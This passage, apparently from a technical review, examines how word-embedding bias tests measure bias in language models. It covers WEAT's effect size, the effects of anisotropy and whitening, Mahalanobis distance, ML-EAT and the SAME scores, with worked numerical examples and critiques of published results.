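The word score meets this requirement by definition, but the effect size does not. Schröder and colleagues show this with four words. Suppose that *engineer* and *poet* form one target set, and *secretary* and *cook* form the other. *Engineer* and *secretary* both score 0.20, and *poet* and *cook* both score 0. Each set averages 0.10, so the numerator of the effect size is zero and d is zero, even though two of the four words lean male. *Engineer* and *secretary* can have equal scores without having similar vectors.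 If both vectors have length 1, their scores are equal whenever the difference between the vectors is perpendicular to the bias direction.

A model can also have strong stereotypes in both directions and still get a d of zero. If the target sets are {engineer, nurse} and {pilot, secretary}, and in each set the first word scores 0.20 and the second −0.20, d is again zero. Putting *engineer* and *pilot* in one set and *nurse* and *secretary* in the other would raise d to 2 without changing the model. This dependence on grouping is appropriate when testing for one particular stereotype, which is how Caliskan and colleagues used the test, but it makes a low d poor evidence that a model is unbiased.

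Schröder and colleagues call a set of words skewed if it leans towards one side on average, and they give a proof that d is not sensitive to skew. The proof considers one word in each target set, both with the same non-zero score, and concludes that d is zero. This step is faulty because the standard deviation is also zero in that case, which makes d undefined, as they point out elsewhere in the paper. They are still correct that d is not sensitive to skew. In the example with *engineer* and *poet*, the standard deviation is 0.10, and d is zero even though the words lean male by 0.10 on average.

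The effect size d is undefined when every target word has the same score, which is awkward because this includes the ideal case, where every score is zero. Real vectors rarely give exactly equal scores, but the scores can all be very close to zero, and d then depends on the tiny differences between them. For example, career words scoring 0.0003 and 0.0002 and family words scoring −0.0002 and −0.0003 are neutral for almost any practical purpose, but their effect size is 1.96.

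The 2021 paper concludes that high effect sizes are a certain indicator of bias, while low ones are "not that meaningful". The claim about low effect sizes is consistent with May and colleagues' warning that the test cannot show the absence of bias. However, a high d with a low p-value is good evidence that the two target sets differ in their associations, but not that the difference is large.

### Job titles in DistilBERT and GPT

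Some of these problems also occur with real models. In 2024, Schröder and colleagues computed word scores for stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and in OpenAI's original GPT, using 25 gender terms for each attribute set. In DistilBERT, they compared two selections of job titles. The word scores clearly separated male from female titles in the smaller selection and almost separated them in the larger one, but the smaller selection had the lower effect size.

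The variance formula explains how this can happen. Whether two sets overlap depends on the lowest score in one and the highest score in the other, but d depends on the averages and the scatter of all the scores. Suppose the male titles score 0.30 and 0.05 and the female titles score −0.05 and −0.30. The sets don't overlap, but d is only 1.63 because the scores are widely scattered. Now suppose each set has ten titles. Nine male titles score 0.10 and one scores −0.02, while nine female titles score −0.10 and one scores 0.02. These sets do overlap, but d is 1.85 because most of the scores in each set are identical.

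Completely separated sets can have an even lower d if the lists are long. d approaches its lower bound, 2/√(n − 1), when one word's score is far from the others, which are almost equal. This bound is 0.52 for sixteen words and 0.29 for fifty. With the sample formula, it is 2/√n, or 0.50 and 0.28.

Schröder and colleagues suggest that one may call the better separated selection more severely or more obviously biased. That is a reasonable definition of "more biased", but someone who cares about the typical job title might prefer a measure that depends less on the few titles near the boundary. The experiment shows that a higher d doesn't always mean cleaner separation.

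It also varied the job titles within one model, so it is not direct evidence about comparing two models on the same list. The comparison between models gave more support to d. In GPT, the male and female titles had similar score distributions and d was low, while in DistilBERT the two sets were separable or nearly so, and d was high. Schröder and colleagues infer that large differences in effect size can still reveal real differences in bias. They recommend always reporting the p-value as well, and using WEAT to confirm that a bias exists rather than to measure its size.

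### The six occupations in BERT

The 2021 paper has a more dramatic example, but its numbers can't be right as described. Schröder and colleagues computed the word scores of six occupations in BERT, three stereotypically male and three stereotypically female. With *footballer* and *bishop* as X and *hairdresser* and *sociologist* as Y, d was 1.7299. They then replaced *bishop* with *lawmaker* and *sociologist* with *nurse*, which they describe as more extreme according to the word scores. d fell to 0.000016, although one would expect it to stay high. When they replaced only *sociologist*, d was −0.0865.

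More extreme words can lower d. If both words in X score 0.10 and both words in Y score −0.10, d is 2.00. Raising one of the scores in X to 0.50 increases the difference between the averages from 0.20 to 0.40, but it also adds scatter, so d falls to 1.63.

However, d cannot fall below 1.15 with the population formula, or 1.00 with the sample formula, as long as both words in X score higher than both words in Y. (The reported 1.7299 is just below 1.7321, the sample formula's maximum for four words, so the calculation probably used that formula.) An effect size of almost zero means that the two sets have almost the same average score, which is impossible if *footballer* and *lawmaker* lean further towards the male side than *hairdresser* and *nurse* do.

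The reported values are consistent if *nurse* leans strongly male. Replacing *sociologist* with *nurse* raised the average of Y to the average of X. Only one of the two words in Y changed, so *nurse* must score higher than *sociologist* by about twice the original difference between the averages. It would therefore lean more male than the average of *footballer* and *bishop*, which contradicts the description of the words. There may have been an error in the score for *nurse*, the sorting of the words or the code.

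A 2022 version of the paper by Schröder and colleagues uses the same example, with the same three values, to argue that a larger or smaller d cannot be read as more or less bias. That conclusion follows from the algebra without the example, and the DistilBERT experiment is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

### Are standardised effects comparable?

Statisticians debated similar comparisons long before WEAT. A standardised effect is one divided by a standard deviation, while a simple effect stays in its original units. Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, argues that psychologists should usually report simple effects, because a standardised effect changes with the sample's variability even if the effect itself does not.

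One of his examples is an experiment by Buchner and Mayr on negative priming, in which people respond more slowly to something they have just had to ignore. Older adults slowed by an average of 86 milliseconds and younger adults by 53, but the standardised effect was smaller for the older adults (0.58) than for the younger (0.83). The order reversed because the older adults' responses varied more. The figures imply standard deviations of about 148 milliseconds for the older adults and 64 for the younger.

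The same reversal can happen with word scores, as in the invented models with effect sizes of 1.90 and 2.00. Measurement error could also cause it. Baguley notes that an unreliable measure inflates the standard deviation and so reduces the standardised effect. Word vectors learned from few examples are likely to be noisier than those learned from many. A model trained on less text could therefore have a lower d than another model with the same average associations, only because noise spreads out its word scores.

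Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) had already objected to such measures in epidemiology, in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*. Their objection covers correlations, and d is twice a correlation. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* shows the problem with a simulation. In both of its populations, a one-unit increase in x goes with a two-unit increase in y, but the standardised coefficients can differ if x varies more in one population than in the other. For example, if y also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 0.71 when x has a standard deviation of 1 and 0.95 when x has a standard deviation of 3.

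Other researchers defend standardising. An article in The Psychologist argues that standardised effects help readers to understand and compare results when a measure is specific to one study, as is often the case in psychology. It accepts that simple effects may be enough for familiar units, such as weight, or for standard tests. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, recommends a form of standardising as a default for regression. This is a weaker precedent for WEAT, because Gelman's main purpose is to put the different inputs to an analysis on a common scale, not to compare effects between populations.

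The IAT is a closer precedent. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, compared ways of scoring the test, partly by how well they resisted distortion from differences in response speed. People who respond slowly tend to show larger differences in milliseconds between the two combined tasks, much as models with a large attribute distance tend to have larger word scores. The improved score, called D, divides each person's difference by the standard deviation of their response times across both tasks, which is almost the same calculation as the WEAT effect size. *Understanding and Using the Brief Implicit Association Test* reports seven studies of a shorter form of the test, in which the D algorithms outperformed other scoring methods on criteria such as sensitivity to known effects and resistance to the influence of average response time.

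This is good evidence that dividing by a standard deviation can remove an unwanted difference in scale, but it doesn't establish that the same division makes WEAT scores comparable. Researchers checked D against other measures of the same attitudes and against known differences between groups of people. We would need to check d similarly, against biases of known size in models, because its standard deviation depends on the spread of the target words' own associations as well as the attribute distance.

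The case for simple effects is also weaker for WEAT than for reaction times, because the scale of the word score changes with the attribute distance, whereas a millisecond is the same in every experiment. Baguley allows standardising when similar effects come in different units, but warns that a common scale does not by itself make a comparison legitimate. As an alternative, he mentions expressing a score as a percentage of the maximum possible. For a word score, that maximum is the attribute distance, and dividing by it gives the word's cosine with the bias direction. Unlike d, this cosine still distinguishes a strong lean from a weak one.

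## What happens when a model's vectors all point in similar directions?

In many models, two random words have a high cosine similarity even if their meanings are unrelated, which researchers call anisotropy. If every vector shared one direction to the same degree, the word scores and the attribute distance would shrink, but the effect size d would stay the same. In real models, the shared part varies from word to word, and a few dimensions can dominate the cosines, so anisotropy can change d as well. Whitening, the main correction proposed for WEAT, removes the shared direction but may also remove associations that the model has learned.

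### How similar are unrelated words?

The usual measure of anisotropy is the mean cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors. It is close to 0 if the vectors spread evenly in all directions and 1 if they all point the same way. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports this measure for words sampled from Wikipedia. It was 0.13 for word2vec and 0.10 for GloVe, which are static models. Among contextual models, it was 0.89 in the last layer of GPT-2 and 0.98 in the eleventh of XLNet's twelve layers.

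More recent models vary widely. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured nineteen text embedding models, including these nine.

| Model | Training | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | Text similarity | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| BGE-large | Text similarity | 0.31 | 0.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Text similarity | 0.41 | 2.6% |
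| Mistral-7B | Language modelling | 0.47 | 3.2% |
| BERT-base | Language modelling | 0.55 | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Language modelling | 0.57 | 15.0% |
| E5-large | Text similarity | 0.70 | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | Language modelling | 0.95 | 8.4% |
| GPT-2 | Language modelling | 1.00 | 41.1% |

A model's mean cosine and its largest dimension's share of the variance measure different things. In E5-large, random texts have a mean cosine of 0.70, but no single dimension accounts for more than 0.2 per cent of the variance. Parupudi tested whether other simple measures of similarity agreed with human labels better than cosine did. Across the nineteen models, their advantage over cosine correlated at 0.95 with the largest dimension's share of the variance, but at only 0.69 with the mean cosine. A dominant dimension is therefore stronger evidence than a high mean cosine that cosine works badly.

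Both figures depend on the layer and on the texts that the researcher samples, so comparisons are safest within one study. They can also depend on the prompt, because many recent embedding models take an instruction with the text. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, used IsoScore, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when variance is spread more evenly across directions. The model gte-Qwen2 scored 0.005 with prompts for classification and 0.078 with prompts for judging similarity. A WEAT result for a model that takes prompts therefore describes the model and its prompt together.

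### What a shared direction does to the scores

Suppose that every word's unit vector û consists of the same amount of a shared direction m and a remainder r at right angles to it:

û = √ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · r

Here m and r have length 1, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The cosine between words u and v is then

cos(u, v) = ρ + (1 − ρ) · cos(r_u, r_v)

If the remainders of unrelated words have an average cosine of zero, ρ is the mean cosine of random word pairs. The shared direction multiplies the cosine between two words' remainders by 1 − ρ and then adds ρ. The word score subtracts one mean cosine from another, so the added ρ cancels and only the factor of 1 − ρ remains.

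This compression has two equal parts. The attribute distance shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), because the shared component cancels in â − b̂, leaving only the shortened remainders. The word's cosine with the bias direction shrinks by the same factor, because more of the word's vector now points along m. The table shows both effects for *salary*, using its earlier score of 0.10 and attribute distance of 0.80 as the case with no shared direction.

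| Mean cosine of random pairs (ρ) | Attribute distance | Cosine of *salary* with the bias direction | Score of *salary* | Effect size d of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 1.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.088 | 0.050 | 1.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 1.86 |
| 0.997 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.0003 | 1.86 |

Dividing a word score by the attribute distance, as SAME does, therefore removes only one of the two factors. Both factors cancel in the effect size d, and neither changes the p-value.

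### What d does not cancel

The calculation assumes that every word has the same amount of the shared direction. This assumption matters because, as Timkey and van Schijndel explain, a dimension with a large but constant value raises all the cosines without affecting which pairs are more similar than others. If the value instead varies greatly between words, the dimension can determine which pairs are similar, even if its average is zero and it leaves the mean cosine low.

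Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether a few dimensions dominate cosine similarity by deleting the dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine and recomputing the cosines. In word2vec, the cosines without the top dimension still explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the original ones. In the eleventh layer of BERT, they explained only 5 per cent after one of the 768 dimensions was deleted. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 82 per cent after one deletion and 23 per cent after three. Timkey and van Schijndel call the dominant dimensions "rogue dimensions". They found that these dimensions were not the ones with the most influence on the models' predictions, and that they correlated strongly with punctuation and a word's position in the text. In such a layer, the WEAT effect size d may largely measure whether the career and family words differ along one or two dimensions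 that have little to do with gender.

A shared component whose strength varies between words can also create an effect size where there is no association. Suppose the male terms have an average component of 0.70 along m and the female terms 0.60, and the remainders contribute nothing to any word score. Each target word's score is then its component along m multiplied by 0.10, the difference between those averages. If the two career words have components of 0.80 and 0.70 and the two family words 0.50 and 0.40, the scores are 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04, and d is 1.90.

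Word frequency can make vectors point in similar directions. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained static embeddings on Wikipedia and found that pairs of frequent words had higher cosines than other pairs. Cosines still depended on frequency after they randomly shuffled all the words in the corpus, which preserved the frequencies but destroyed the contexts.

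They then deleted random sentences containing *he*, which reduced its count from about 12 million to as few as 10,000, while the count of *she* hardly changed. As *he* became rarer, frequent words in GloVe moved towards *she* and rare words moved towards *he*. With few enough uses of *he*, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* tended to score as male. In FastText, another static method, all the words moved towards *she*. The effect size would cancel the part of the FastText shift that every word shared, but not the opposite movements in GloVe if one target set contained more frequent words than the other.

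### Whitening the vectors

Whitening is a transformation that gives a set of vectors a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki) proposes applying a version called zero-phase component analysis (ZCA) before WEAT.

The tester first passes a large sample of text through the model and computes the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. The next step is to centre each word vector x from the test by subtracting μ. The tester then multiplies the result by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix:

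z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Multiplying by this matrix divides a vector's component along each main direction of variation by the standard deviation in that direction. Suppose that centred vectors in two dimensions have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along the other. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because both lie mostly along the first axis. Whitening divides their first entries by 10, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. The last step is to compute WEAT as usual from the whitened vectors.

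Ono and colleagues chose ZCA because it moves the vectors least of all the transformations that equalise the variance. This choice should not affect WEAT scores. The version of whitening in *WhiteningBERT* (2021) would give the same scores from the same sample, because it differs from ZCA only by a rotation and an overall scale, which don't change the angle between two vectors.

### Seventy effect sizes before and after

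Ono and colleagues ran the ten tests of Caliskan and colleagues on seven models. Two were static models, word2vec and 100-dimensional GloVe. The other five were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and two SimCSE models, which are versions of BERT or RoBERTa with further training that spreads their vectors out. For these five, the researchers averaged each word's vectors over up to 20 sentences.

Whitening reduced the mean cosine of random vectors to 0.04 or less in every model. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance at the 5 per cent level, 10 gained it and 48 kept their status. The last column below shows the average size of the change in d, calculated from the effect sizes the study lists.

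| Model | Mean cosine before whitening | Results that changed significance, out of 10 | Average change in d, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 | 0.45 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 0.27 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 4 | 0.29 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 3 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 5 | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 | 1.05 |

Some of the changes were very large. In GPT-2, the effect size d rose from −0.87 to 1.05 for musical instruments and weapons against pleasant and unpleasant words, and from −0.01 to 1.55 for mental and physical diseases against temporary and permanent. The effect size changed sign in six of GPT-2's ten tests. Eight of the twelve results that lost significance came from tests with European American and African American names. For example, d for the longest of the three name tests fell from 0.95 to 0.24 in GloVe and from 0.55 to −0.30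 in BERT.

In GPT-2's original vectors, weapons were more closely associated with pleasant words than instruments were, and whitening reversed this. The original p-value was 0.9993 on a one-sided test, meaning that almost every random division of the words gave a higher statistic than the real one. This is strong evidence of an association in the opposite direction to the one tested. Because the p-value was so high, the study describes whitening as revealing an association rather than reversing one.

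The static models' results also appear to contain a duplicate. Two of the name tests use different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, but their effect sizes match to two decimal places in both GloVe and word2vec, before and after whitening. Ono and colleagues report 1.31 for both tests on word2vec, whereas *Measuring Biases of Word Embeddings* (Azarpanah and Farhadloo, 2021) reports 1.31 and 0.72 on word2vec vectors from the same source, Google News. Ono and colleagues may have run the same lists twice, which would affect only two of the 70 combinations.

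### Do the changes correct an error?

Ono and colleagues say their results are consistent with severe anisotropy compressing the cosines until real associations are no longer significant. Uniform compression could not have this effect, because it would change neither d nor the p-value. Elsewhere they correctly say that anisotropy affects d when it distorts the word sets unequally.

The table supports this second explanation. If the mean cosine determined how much d changed, RoBERTa should have changed far more than word2vec, but its average change was slightly smaller. GPT-2 changed most, and it also has by far the most dominant dimension in Parupudi's measurements. The changes therefore come from the uneven part of the anisotropy, from the whitening itself, or from both.

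There is good evidence that whitening improves GPT-2's vectors overall. On WordSim-353, a list of word pairs that people rated for similarity, the correlation between GPT-2's cosines and the ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.62. Whitening also produced a significant preference for instruments over weapons in GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. This preference is one of the most reliable IAT findings, and a model trained on human text would probably learn it.

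The results for the other models give less support to whitening. On the same list of word pairs, word2vec's correlation fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66, and SimCSE-RoBERTa's stayed at about 0.53. Yet SimCSE-RoBERTa's d fell from 1.47 to 0.15 for instruments and weapons, and from 1.12 to −0.78 for mental and physical diseases. If it counts in favour of whitening that a preference for instruments appeared in three models, it must count against whitening that the preference nearly disappeared in SimCSE-RoBERTa.

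One reason may be that, for the five contextual models, Ono and colleagues estimated the mean μ and covariance Σ from sentence vectors but applied the transformation to word vectors. They used sentences because these models can behave oddly when given isolated words. Sentence vectors and word vectors can have different means and vary in different directions, so the transformed test words may not have a mean of zero or an even variance. Ono and colleagues also added 0.001 to every variance before inverting the matrix, to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, and did not test other values. A fixed constant has more effect in a model with short vectors than in one with long vectors.

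### Can whitening remove real associations?

A direction can have high variance because it is meaningful. Whitening divides each vector's component along a direction by the standard deviation in that direction, so it divides the direction's contribution to the dot product of two vectors by the variance. If the gender direction has four times the variance of a typical direction, it will count a quarter as much after whitening, relative to the typical direction, as it did before. Directions with little variance, which may be mostly noise, will count for more.

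Parupudi found that removing the ten directions with the most variance helped some models and hurt others. In the nine models with a dominant dimension, the average correlation between cosines and human labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions did much less to reduce the advantage of other similarity measures over cosine, so the dominant directions caused much of cosine's disadvantage. In the other ten models, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014 on average, probably because those directions carried useful information.

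Tsukagoshi and Sasano give a more extreme case. With prompts for classification, gte-Qwen2 had very uneven variance, but it scored 76.3 on average using only the first two of its 3,584 dimensions, compared with 75.7 for E5-large using all 1,024. Much of the information for the task was evidently concentrated in a few directions. Whitening such vectors could reduce the influence of the distinctions that the prompt was meant to bring out.

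Whitening can also remove a real difference between models. Suppose gender accounts for four times as much variance in model 1 as in model 2 because model 1 links ordinary words more strongly with gender. Whitening removes this difference because it gives every direction a variance of 1 in both models. A whitened vector shows how far a word leans in each direction relative to the spread of the reference sample, so, like d, it doesn't preserve a difference in strength that applies equally to all words.

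The result of whitening also depends on which words are in the sample and how much each one counts. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weights words by their frequency when computing the mean and covariance, so *the* counts for far more than a rare word. On GloVe, word2vec and FastText, this gave better results on sentence similarity than counting every word equally, but that doesn't show that frequency weights are better for measuring bias. Whitening the same model in these two ways could produce different effect sizes, so anyone comparing whitened models should at least use the same reference words and weights for each.

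Ono and colleagues recommend reporting scores from both the original and the whitened vectors. This is sensible because a result that remains after whitening is less likely to come from a dominant direction. If the result disappears, it could have been either an artifact or a real association that lay along a dominant direction.

### Distances instead of cosines

Another way to account for uneven variance is to replace cosine with Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance between two vectors relative to the variance in each direction:

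distance(u, v) = √[(u − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − v)]

The Mahalanobis distance between u and v equals their Euclidean distance after whitening. Whitening turns u − v into Σ^(−1/2)(u − v), and the squared length of that vector is (u − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − v). The mean μ cancels in the subtraction.

Azarpanah and Farhadloo ran the ten WEAT tests on GloVe, word2vec, ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2 with four measures: cosine, Euclidean distance, Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between entries) and Mahalanobis distance. They conclude that the biases are smallest with Mahalanobis distance and largest with Euclidean distance.

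The study's figures support the claim about Mahalanobis distance better than the one about Euclidean distance. Averaged over several ways of combining the similarities within each attribute set, such as the mean, median or maximum, the effect size was 0.72 for cosine, 0.67 for Euclidean distance, 0.63 for Manhattan distance and 0.58 for Mahalanobis distance. With the mean, which the standard test uses, Euclidean distance and cosine were almost equal, at about 0.88 and 0.87, while Mahalanobis distance gave 0.67. The study also ignores the sign of the effect size d, so even random associations would give a positive average, of about 0.4 for sixteen target words.

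When Azarpanah and Farhadloo replaced cosine with Mahalanobis distance, GloVe's scores on the three name tests fell from 1.41, 1.50 and 1.28 to 0.57, 0.30 and 0.17, while its score on the flowers and insects test stayed at about 1.5. These results resemble those of Ono and colleagues, but they don't show directly what whitening a whole model would do. Azarpanah and Farhadloo estimated the covariance from the attribute words and added synonyms, rather than from the whole vocabulary, and a few dozen words provide little information about the covariance of hundreds of dimensions.

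### Looking beneath the effect size

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, take a different approach. They leave the vectors as they are and report the quantities that d combines. Their Multilevel Embedding Association Test has three levels:

- Level 1 is the usual effect size d.
- Level 2 gives a separate effect size for each target set. It takes the mean cosine of the set with each attribute word, subtracts the average for B from the average for A and divides by the standard deviation over all the attribute words. Its permutation test shuffles the attribute words.
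- Level 3 gives the mean and standard deviation of the cosines for each of the four pairings of a target set with an attribute set.

Two of the original tests on GloVe have almost the same d but differ at the other levels. An asterisk marks a significant result at Level 2.

| | Flowers (X) and insects (Y) | European American (X) and African American (Y) names |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: d | 1.50 | 1.49 |
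| Level 2: X alone | 0.60* | 0.35 |
| Level 2: Y alone | −0.69* | −0.39 |
| Level 3: X with pleasant, unpleasant | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.11, 0.08 |
| Level 3: Y with pleasant, unpleasant | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.00, 0.01 |

Flowers are closer to the pleasant words and insects to the unpleasant ones. Neither set of names is significantly closer to either. The rounded cosines give a difference between average word scores of about 0.09 for flowers and insects but only about 0.04 for the names. The effect sizes are equal because the names' scores also vary less.

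The African American names have cosines close to zero with both sets of attributes, which Wolfe and colleagues attribute to a lack of training text containing those names. The European American names have higher cosines with both sets. This is the kind of unequal shared component that d doesn't cancel, and it may be why scores on the name tests fell so much after whitening. Repeating the tests with names matched for frequency would help check this.

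Level 2 can also change how we interpret a comparison between embeddings. Wolfe and colleagues tested vectors trained on books from successive decades and found that d for mathematics and arts against male and female terms rose from 0.07 around 1960 to 1.25 in the 1990s. But the separate Level 2 effect sizes for the 1990s were only 0.38 for mathematics and −0.18 for arts, and neither was significant. They infer that the underlying pattern had not changed. That inference is too strong, since a test with eight attribute words in each set can easily miss a real association. But the separate effect sizes show that a d of 1.25 need not mean that either subject leans strongly towards one gender.

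Level 3 is a check for anisotropy, which means that a model's vectors all point in similar directions. In the smallest GPT-2 model, all the mean cosines were between 0.97 and 0.99, with standard deviations of 0.01 or less, and only one of the ten effect sizes was significant. In GPT-2 XL, which has about twelve times as many parameters, the mean cosines ranged from 0.18 to 0.49 and eight effect sizes were significant. Wolfe and colleagues advise against relying on effect sizes from the smaller model.

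Comparing the results of Wolfe and colleagues with those of Ono and colleagues supports this advice. Both studies used the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 to test young and old people's names against pleasant and unpleasant words. Wolfe and colleagues used a sentence template from May and colleagues and found a d of −0.44. Ono and colleagues averaged over sentences from Wikipedia and found a d of 1.25, a result for which they did not whiten the vectors.

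However, Level 3 doesn't distinguish a harmless shared direction from a harmful one. Cosines near 0.95 could come from a constant component, which leaves d unchanged, or from a few dimensions that determine d. A more direct check is to remove the one to three dimensions that contribute most to the cosines and compute d again. If d changes sign, it depended on those dimensions, and comparing it with another model's d would provide little information about bias.

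## Which normalised scores have been proposed, and what does each correct?

Dividing a word score by the attribute distance gives the cosine between the word and the bias direction. SAME and Direct Bias average the absolute values of these cosines over a set of words, while RIPA multiplies the cosine by the length of the word's vector. All three remove the effect of the attribute distance. Unlike the effect size d, they don't divide by the spread of the target words' scores. They still depend on other features of a model, including how many dimensions its vectors have.

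### SAME for two groups

SAME stands for Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings. Schröder and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2024), in *The SAME Score*, revised the version for several groups. With two attribute sets, the score of a single word is

SAME(w) = s(w, A, B) / ‖â − b̂‖ = cos(w, â − b̂)

and the score of a set of target words T is

SAME(T) = mean of |SAME(w)| over all w in T

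In the worked example with an attribute distance of 0.80, *salary* scores 0.125, *office* 0.075, *wedding* −0.15 and *home* −0.05. The mean of their absolute values is 0.10, which the tester can calculate without sorting the target words into X and Y.

The word score is older than SAME. *SemAxis* (2018) scores a word by its cosine with an axis between two poles, such as positive and negative words. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) lists three formulas for such axes. The first takes the difference between a word's similarities to the two poles, the second its similarity to the difference between the pole averages, and the third its similarity to the average difference between paired words. If all the pole vectors have length 1, the first equals the second multiplied by the attribute distance. If each pole word belongs to exactly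 one pair, the second and third are the same, because the average difference between paired words equals the difference between the pole averages.

Schröder and colleagues added the average of absolute values and proved that it meets their two requirements. SAME is unbiased-trustworthy because the attribute distance is positive, so SAME(w) is zero exactly when the word score is zero, that is, when w is equally similar to both sets. A mean of absolute values is zero only if every value is zero, so words that lean in opposite directions can't cancel out the way they can in d.

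SAME is also magnitude-comparable. A cosine can't exceed 1 in absolute value, so SAME(T) lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if every target vector is perpendicular to the bias direction and 1 if every target vector is parallel to it, in either direction. Both extremes are possible for any two attribute sets with different averages, although scores for real words may fall well below 1, as they do with the word score.

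### What the absolute value hides

Putting SAME's word scores into the formula for d leaves d unchanged, at 1.86 in the worked example, because SAME divides every score by the same number, which cancels out in the formula. The two tests give different results for a set of words because SAME averages the absolute values of the word scores instead of using the effect-size formula.

That average can be the same for very different patterns. In each row below, the four target words have cosines of 0.10 or −0.10 with a male-minus-female bias direction.

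| Pattern | *salary* | *office* | *wedding* | *home* | SAME | Mean | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Reversed stereotype | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | −2 |
| All words lean male | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | Undefined |
| Mixed within each set | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

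Schröder and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that the aggregate score doesn't distinguish a stereotype from its inverse. Two models can therefore have equal SAME scores even if one associates careers with men and the other with women.

The 2021 version also defines two scores that recover some of this information. Skew is the mean of the signed cosines, and shows whether the words lean towards one group overall. Stereotype is their standard deviation, and shows how much the words differ from one another. Neither score is unbiased-trustworthy alone, but they are both zero at once only if every word is neutral. Their squares sum to the mean squared cosine, so they split the overall bias into a part that all the words share and a part that varies between them.

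The printed formula for stereotype mistakenly divides by the number of words outside the square root instead of inside. For the worked example, this gives 0.054 instead of the standard deviation, 0.108. The result would also shrink as the word list grew, even if the spread of the cosines stayed the same. The accompanying text and the proof of the score's limits both use the ordinary standard deviation, so Schröder and colleagues probably intended that.

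The stereotype score still doesn't show which words lean which way. A test for a particular stereotype could subtract the average cosine of the family words from that of the career words. In the worked example this gives 0.10 − (−0.10) = 0.20, and a reversed stereotype would give −0.20. Schröder and colleagues considered contrasting two target sets in this way but decided against it because leanings within a set can cancel out. This is a good reason not to use the difference as a general measure of bias. It matters less when the only question is whether career words lean more male than family words, and there the difference has an advantage over d because it shrinks when the associations weaken.

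### Three or more groups

*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) extends WEAT to any number of groups, such as several religions, by generalising the test statistic. With two target sets of equal size, its formula gives half the difference between their average word scores, so it still contains the attribute distance.

The 2024 version of SAME handles several groups by measuring how much of a word's vector lies in the space that separates them:

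1. Choose a default group, and take the direction from its average attribute vector to that of each other group.
2. Scale the first of these directions to length 1.
3. From each later direction, subtract the parts that lie along the earlier ones, then scale what remains to length 1. If nothing remains, leave that direction out.
4. Compute the word's cosine with each resulting direction, square the cosines, add them up and take the square root.

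The third step produces an orthonormal basis, a set of vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. A word's score is 0 if the word is equally similar to all the groups and 1 if its vector lies entirely in the space that separates them. As with two groups, the score of a set of words is the average of the words' scores.

The order of the groups affects the individual cosines but not the overall score. Suppose the default group is Christian, and the directions from Christian to Muslim terms and from Christian to Jewish terms are 60° apart. A word has a cosine of 0.06 with the Muslim direction and 0.08 with the part of the Jewish direction perpendicular to it, so its score is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10. If the tester starts with the Jewish direction instead, the same word has a cosine of 0.099 with that direction and only 0.012 with the perpendicular part of the Muslim one. The score is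 still 0.10, but a reader of the separate cosines would probably draw a different conclusion about which group matters.

Changing the default group also changes the parts but not the total, because the differences between the group averages span the same space whichever group is the default. Schröder and colleagues warn that the parts are relative to the default group, and that the first direction's part includes whatever that direction shares with later ones. They recommend checking how strongly the directions correlate before interpreting the parts.

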